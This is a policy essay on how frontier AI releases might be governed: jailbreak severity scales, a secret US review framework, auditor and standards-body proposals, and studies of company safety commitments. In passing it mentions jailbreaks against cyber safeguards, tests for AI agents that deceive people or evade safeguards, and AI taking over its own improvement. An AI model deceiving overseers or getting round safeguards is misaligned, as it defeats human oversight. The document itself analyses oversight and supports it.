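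The capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The low rating is right for a flaw that people have had years to fix. However, the baseline also includes other publicly available models, so the scale is open to the same risk creep as other marginal limits with a moving baseline.

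### Which level should take a model offline

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast it responds to jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It does not name a level at which it would withdraw the model or a government should require it to.

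On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored close to zero for capability gain. If officials had disagreed, both sides could have run the same tasks on other models and compared the results. The scale would have made much of the June argument testable. But even if both sides had agreed on a rating of CJS-2, or medium severity, Anthropic could still have argued that it called for a better filter, and the Commerce Department that it called for a suspension.

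CNAS proposed four axes before Anthropic published the draft. They are similar to the draft's, except that CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an AI agent's extended task. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the jailbreak's severity, and lists responses ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. It does not assign particular responses to particular severity levels either.

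A rule would probably need to consider how long a fix will take as well as the CJS level. Suspending a model used by millions does little good if only a trusted researcher knows the technique and the developer can block it the same day. Suspension makes more sense if the technique is spreading online and a fix will take weeks. A government could, for example, require suspension for any finding at CJS-3 or above that the developer has not blocked within 48 hours. These thresholds would be debatable, but the developer would know them before release.

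Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two researchers who find jailbreaks, support the CJS scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), but object that developers grade reports about their own models. A finding that one company treats as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Developers also have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. CNAS would give that work to CAISI and the NSA.

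### The framework and the scale against the five tests

| | August framework | CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Jailbreaks that affect a model's cyber safeguards |
| Measurement | A classified benchmark of cyber capability | Four scores, added together |
| Pass mark | A secret threshold for review, and none known for release | None |
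| Consequence of a fail | None known, though the government may ask for a limited release | Faster fixes, with no rule for withdrawal |
| Outside verification | Government testers, whose findings are secret | A public method, but usually the developer's own grade |

The benchmark measures what a model can do and the scale measures how badly its safeguards have failed, so an official could use them together by requiring more resistance to jailbreaks from models that score higher on the benchmark. Neither would help much with an open model, whose users can remove the safeguards, or with a model that acts harmfully without anyone asking it to.

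In June 2026 officials had neither a benchmark nor a procedure, which is why Ball could say that nobody knew the requirements. Officials reviewing Astra in August had both, and may also have had a secret pass mark.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising the answers, as GPT-6 Astra may have done with part of ExploitBench. A cyber benchmark may also contain unpatched software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. Developers also want confidentiality, because they hand over valuable models weeks before competitors can see them.

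In September 2026, more than two dozen groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, requests the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but concedes that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

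Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the largest developers, who have read the rules and helped shape them. Stan notes that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent when officials previewed the framework. An exemption for open models protects some of these companies for now, but they cannot read its terms or tell how long it will last.

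Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approves a friendly company's model and delays a rival's, but it cites no evidence that this has happened. The US administration was, however, already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so even a well-founded restriction could look like retaliation. A published rule would help officials acting in good faith show that it was not.

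The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their staff could check the benchmark without publishing it.

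The arguments for secrecy therefore justify hiding the test questions and some of the results, but not the whole framework. Medical boards keep their exam questions secret but tell candidates which subjects the exam covers, what score they need and how to appeal. The White House could similarly publish its definition of a covered model, the test result that would lead it to seek a delay, and how a developer can challenge the decision. Publishing these would not help anyone cheat on the benchmark or attack a bank. But it would commit the government to applying the same rule to future cases like Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and officials may prefer to keep their discretion.

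## Proposals for a standards body and licensed auditors

The US government kept its review framework secret. In 2026, several people publicly proposed deciding who should write a standard and who should check compliance before working out what the standard should contain.

### Ball's licensed auditors

Dean Ball's plan in Hyperdimensional starts from the leading companies' own safety frameworks because nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and those companies are in the best position to write good ones. Ball would require large developers nationwide to publish such frameworks, as some states already do.

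Outsiders cannot tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. They will also see less of what matters as companies use their models internally to build stronger ones. Ball wants outside experts to audit each company's compliance and its control over automated AI research. Auditors would assess the company as a whole instead of approving models one by one.

Ball would give this work to private auditors licensed by the government. They could pay more than the government, obtain computing power faster and invent new methods, such as continuous AI-assisted audits. Other countries might also trust a private auditor more than an American agency. Some auditors could specialise in cyberattacks, biology or self-improving AI. Fathom, with which Ball is affiliated, calls such auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs).

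The government could require certification, or reward it with contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Even without a legal requirement, Ball expects that insurers and large corporate customers would avoid an uncertified company.

Auditors working inside the companies would learn which precautions work, and Ball thinks they could converge on best practices after a few years. The auditors or a government agency could then write those practices down as a common standard.

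This plan would not have settled the cases of June 2026. A certificate could have shown that Anthropic followed its policy, but not whether the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. The plan would also appeal to the companies, one of which Ball was about to join, because it starts from rules they wrote themselves.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new body to test AI models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices US brokerages under the supervision of a federal agency.

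The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough on them, including open and foreign models, would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

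Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models on them, and to coordinate a slowdown if one becomes necessary. Unlike Ball's plan, his sets a clear consequence for individual models that fail. But the benchmarks determine only which models need a review. The body would still have to choose the pass mark, and someone would have to decide when the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory.

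Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private version, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

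In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The working group had not decided whether the body would run tests itself. Unless a law backed the standards, a developer could still legally release a model that failed to meet them.

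Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord promising internal and external audits, and that the administration was considering making it binding.

### Versions that would bind by law

Illinois already requires audits under SB 315, which otherwise follows the approach of California's SB 53, as Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment noted. Laws of this type let companies write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor will presumably have to rely mainly on the developer's own rules.

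Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Both would use independent verification organizations (IVOs). Ball called the June draft imperfect but very close to the system of licensed auditors.

Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the FRONTIER Act would require an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But neither bill requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model, so a developer could release one unless an auditor reported such a risk and the Secretary acted on it. The Secretary also heads the department that restricted Fable 5, so the arrangement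 would do little to protect decisions from politics.

Sexton wants mandatory vetting instead. Either CAISI, the government's AI testing body, or licensed auditors would evaluate each frontier model, and developers could not publicly release a model that failed. Any decision to block a release would have a time limit and be as easy to reverse as possible. This rule is much clearer about consequences, but it asks evaluators to judge whether a model is safe to release, a standard no more precise than SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk".

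In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework called for outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. A government agency would make the final decision.

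On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- control over the pace of frontier development.

Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

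Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by developers and third parties. Governments would set the safety standards, using practices that industry has already developed. Legislation would also give governments graduated powers in advance, from demanding more tests to restricting access to computing power.

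| | Who tests | Against what | Who can block a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors | Presumably the developer's own framework | Nobody, under the California model it follows | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors | The company's safety claims and procedures | Nobody has to decide before launch | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | The company's safety claims and procedures | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Introduced, not passed |
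| Sexton, for Third Way | CAISI or licensed auditors | Whether the model is safe to release | The vetting system, if the model fails | Proposal |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | Qualified third parties | High safety standards, not yet written | A government agency | Proposal |
| Microsoft | Government, as well as developers and third parties | Standards that governments would set | Government | Proposal |

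Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled but expects this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Auditing a company against its own policy

Ball acknowledges the central objection to licensed auditors, that they would only check whether a company follows its own rules. A company with weak rules can earn a certificate by following them.

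An auditor who checks companies only against their own promises may even have to fail the more careful one. Suppose two companies have equally well-protected models, and skilled testers get past each model's filters after 20 hours. The careful company has promised to delay any model that testers can break within 40 hours, and the lenient company any model they can break within 10. If both release their models, the auditor has to fail the careful company and certify the lenient one. The careful company could regain its certificate by lowering its limit to 15 hours, without making its model any safer.

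This concern is realistic. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, so an auditor who checked compliance on release day would have applied the weaker rule.

When a policy is vague, auditors have to supply their own standard. For example, they would have to decide what it means for OpenAI's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Some auditors might choose a stricter standard than others, and a company that can pick its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

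Even so, compliance audits would be useful. An auditor comparing Anthropic's practice with its policy might have caught the gap in its weapons filters, regardless of how strong the policy was.

Ball replies that there is little time, and that the companies' frameworks will improve with experience. The history of boilers gives this some support. American insurers began inspecting boilers in the 1860s, almost half a century before the first ASME code, and their inspectors learned much about why boilers fail. But the insurers had to pay for explosions, while an AI auditor whose client caused a disaster might lose only its reputation. Boilers also failed often enough for inspectors to learn what to look for. AI auditors would have to learn mostly from tests and near misses, and Ball expects them to do so in years instead of decades.

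The government could avoid the objection by writing the rules first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories publish hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Examiners inside the companies would then check whether the companies follow these public rules. But the agencies would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts still disagree about that. Ball also warned in June that a government standard written immediately could be irrelevant by September.

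Another, smaller change to Ball's plan would be for a licensing agency to require auditors to report where a company's policy is weaker than its rivals'. In the example, these reports would reveal the lenient company's 10-hour limit, and the agency could then set a minimum. The reports would not help if every company's policy were weak.

### Independence, access and capacity

The companies would pay for the tests under both Ball's and Hassabis's plans. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the firms whose debt they rated. FINRA limits the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but members' interests can shift over time.

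Nguyen and colleagues propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This goes further than reserving board seats, but it would still need funding from a neutral source.

Ball's offer of legal protection could weaken another check on companies, their legal liability. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a certificate protected a company in court, the company would gain more from a lenient auditor, and the victims of a bad audit might have nobody to sue.

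Rival developers worry that the largest companies will write rules that exclude everyone else. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which would give outsiders a voice, but the companies' September plan had not settled who could join.

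Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome finding. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They recommend multi-year contracts that tie funding to access, including access to models that only company staff use. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may see more than earlier testers did, but the public will benefit less if these evaluators cannot publish their evidence.

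Government testers would not be paid by the companies whose models they test, but CAISI has a budget of only $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Money would not solve every problem. Ball recounts that the administration hired a CAISI director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired that person within days.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why capacity matters even when testing is mandatory. It examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models but give it no power to block them, and would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and each review occupies one team for 30 days. CAISI would need 600 team-days a year, or at least two teams. If three models arrived on the same day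 with 30-day deadlines, two teams could review only two in time, and the third model's developer could release it untested.

The institute suggests that government assessments could be faster than building a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. Ball answers that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already exist. Either system would have to recruit from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers. 李 reports that possible scientific advisers for the planned standards authority included Paul Christiano, who already advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to create a separate profession of evaluators, but training them would take years.

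## What the cases share and where they differ

A new standards body would have to choose its own pass mark for frontier models, because none of the earlier proposals contains one it could adopt. The table compares the ten cases on the five questions about a release standard. Where a policy has had several versions, the row describes a recent one.

| | Scope | Measurement | Pass mark | Consequence of a fail | Outside verification |
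|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | One model in four sizes | Reader ratings, detection tests | None | Possible delay | Partners OpenAI chose |
| Anthropic's policy | Public models and riskier internal ones | Evidence Anthropic chooses | A "strong argument" | Management decides | Expert review in some cases |
| OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks | Frontier models, mainly at release | Tests the company chooses | Safeguards the company finds adequate | No release (OpenAI), a response plan (DeepMind) | Testers the company selects |
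| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | The developer's own tests | No "unreasonable risk" (SB 1047), none (SB 53) | No release (SB 1047), a fine for breaking one's own rules (SB 53) | Annual audit (SB 1047), none required (SB 53) |
| Numerical risk limits | Frontier models, by type of risk | Risk estimates, still unreliable | A number nobody has filled in | None agreed | No set procedure |
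| Safety cases | One model in one stated use | Depends on the argument | Whatever the regulator sets | No deployment | Independent reviewers |
| Guaranteed safe AI | "Powerful" AI | Mathematical proof | A formal specification, lacking for language models | No use without a proof | Anyone can rerun the proof checker |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Tests the developer chooses | The developer's own tiers | No release until the risk is acceptable | External evaluators and the AI Office |
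| US framework of August 2026 | Closed models, loosely defined | A classified benchmark | None known | None known | Government testers, in secret |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models above a benchmark score | Tests still to be chosen | Still to be chosen | Eventually, no US deployment | The body itself |

### Clear consequences without pass marks

An answer counts here only if an official could apply it to a new model without first making a major decision. By that test, seven of the ten cases have a clear scope. The exceptions are guaranteed safe AI, the US framework and Hassabis's body, which has not chosen its benchmarks. Six have a clear consequence: OpenAI's framework, SB 1047, safety cases, guaranteed safe AI, the EU Code and Hassabis's body. Only three specify a measurement: GPT-2's release, guaranteed safe AI and the US framework. None has a pass mark that works for a general-purpose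 language model.

The proposals therefore specify scope and consequence more often than measurement and pass mark, but the consequences are weaker than this count suggests. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and nobody has yet made safety cases, proofs or Hassabis's tests a legal condition of release. The two remaining cases, OpenAI's framework and the EU Code, forbid a release until the risk is low enough but let the developer decide what is low enough.

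The choice of version also matters, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies tied test results to consequences more firmly than their current ones do.

### What the companies' policies contain

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' policies by counting how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
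| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

The rarest element concerns measurement, which fits the pattern across the ten cases. Conditions for halting are about as common as capability thresholds. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, and companies can use the same word for different rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each company's risk levels required in 2025. Meta would not release a model it rated "high", OpenAI could release one with safeguards, and Microsoft required further review and mitigations. An official would therefore learn little from a "high"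 rating without knowing which company gave it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%.

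SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the strongest practice that any of the twelve had written down.

| Area | Median score | All the strongest practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

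A company that copied its peers' practices could score 54%, three times the median. That is not necessarily a poor result, because SaferAI described its criteria as aspirational. Copying would greatly improve companies' governance but help much less with thresholds. SaferAI suggests that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, companies deserve some blame for weak governance, but the missing thresholds are partly an unsolved research problem.

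The individual scores only partly support the idea that companies specify consequences well. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but only four reached 50% on a clear policy to halt development if safeguards fall short. Companies often explain who will make the decision without saying what would force them to stop. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

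SaferAI identified three weaknesses that make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its policy:

- Discretionary language: policies often say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing, or will take it "as appropriate". A regulator can neither predict what the company will do nor easily prove that it broke a promise.
- Deferred specification: companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of describing them now, so outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards are adequate before the danger arises. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was still researching how to handle models at its highest misalignment level.
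- Weak governance documentation: seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This gives outsiders less reason to expect that a company will apply its policy consistently.

SaferAI concluded that the policies work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way to hold it accountable. Using them for learning is reasonable while the science is young, but SB 53 and the EU Code also rely on them for accountability.

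### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, past incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud narrowly passed, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

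No company in the index scored above a D+ for preparing for the extreme risks of future AI. The index also reports that none of them had run trials with human participants on the flagship models it examined. Such a trial was the most informative test in Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, so at least one important measurement had become less common.

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's safety framework still received the highest grade, a B−. The experts were judging how detailed the whole document was, and a detailed policy can still lack a firm promise to stop.

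### Why the grades differ

These studies mostly grade companies' written policies, so a company with strict private practices can score badly because its public policy is short, and a company can score well on promises it doesn't keep. SaferAI also checked whether a policy contained a threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough to catch a dangerous model.

Graders can disagree even about what a policy's text says. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting development, and no company scored higher, though SaferAI called the wording heavily hedged.

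Rankings also depend on what is counted, so an official who wanted to know which company was safer would get different answers from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's commitments were more explicit. SaferAI notes that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and reports on individual models, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

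The studies agree in places, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, though the institute's own experts decided the grades. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that it ranked third. SaferAI disclosed this, but the ranking deserves less weight.

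The grades also go out of date quickly. METR and SaferAI both examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions.

### Whether companies kept their commitments

Bengio and Clare's report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, called the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain". Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own policies. Most policies were recent, companies published little about how they applied them, and there were no standardised external audits. The report also found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

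Some evidence suggests that the policies change what companies do. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This shows that companies sometimes act on an if-then commitment when the burden is manageable. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if the safeguards were not ready and a rival was about to release a similar model.

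The promise to publish a policy is the easiest to check. By late 2025, 20 companies had joined the Seoul commitments and 12 had published safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, including Mistral AI, and describes documents from IBM and Samsung that covered other subjects. Mistral still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

The most systematic study of company conduct covers an older set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. It turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model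 weights, they averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero.

The low scores are better evidence that the public could not check the companies' promises than that the companies had ignored them. A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and it may have good reason to keep its security measures confidential. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

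xAI provides a more direct example. SaferAI reports that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and limits, although its policy promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded the thresholds in an earlier draft of the policy. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

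Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' policies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. With these included, those 230 made up 48% of 479 changes.

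Readers would often have missed these changes. When companies publicly explained their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. Companies were also more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for faster AI progress, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

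These percentages have weaknesses. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, although Anthropic's policy was among those studied, and no second person independently checked the results. The 64% also leaves out five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit, so it describes the less transparent revisions.

Zhu would require developers to list every significant change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, and an auditor could then tell whether a company had followed its policy or rewritten it first. But a list of changes cannot make a vague promise checkable. Wang and colleagues had to write their own 30 questions because the White House commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them.
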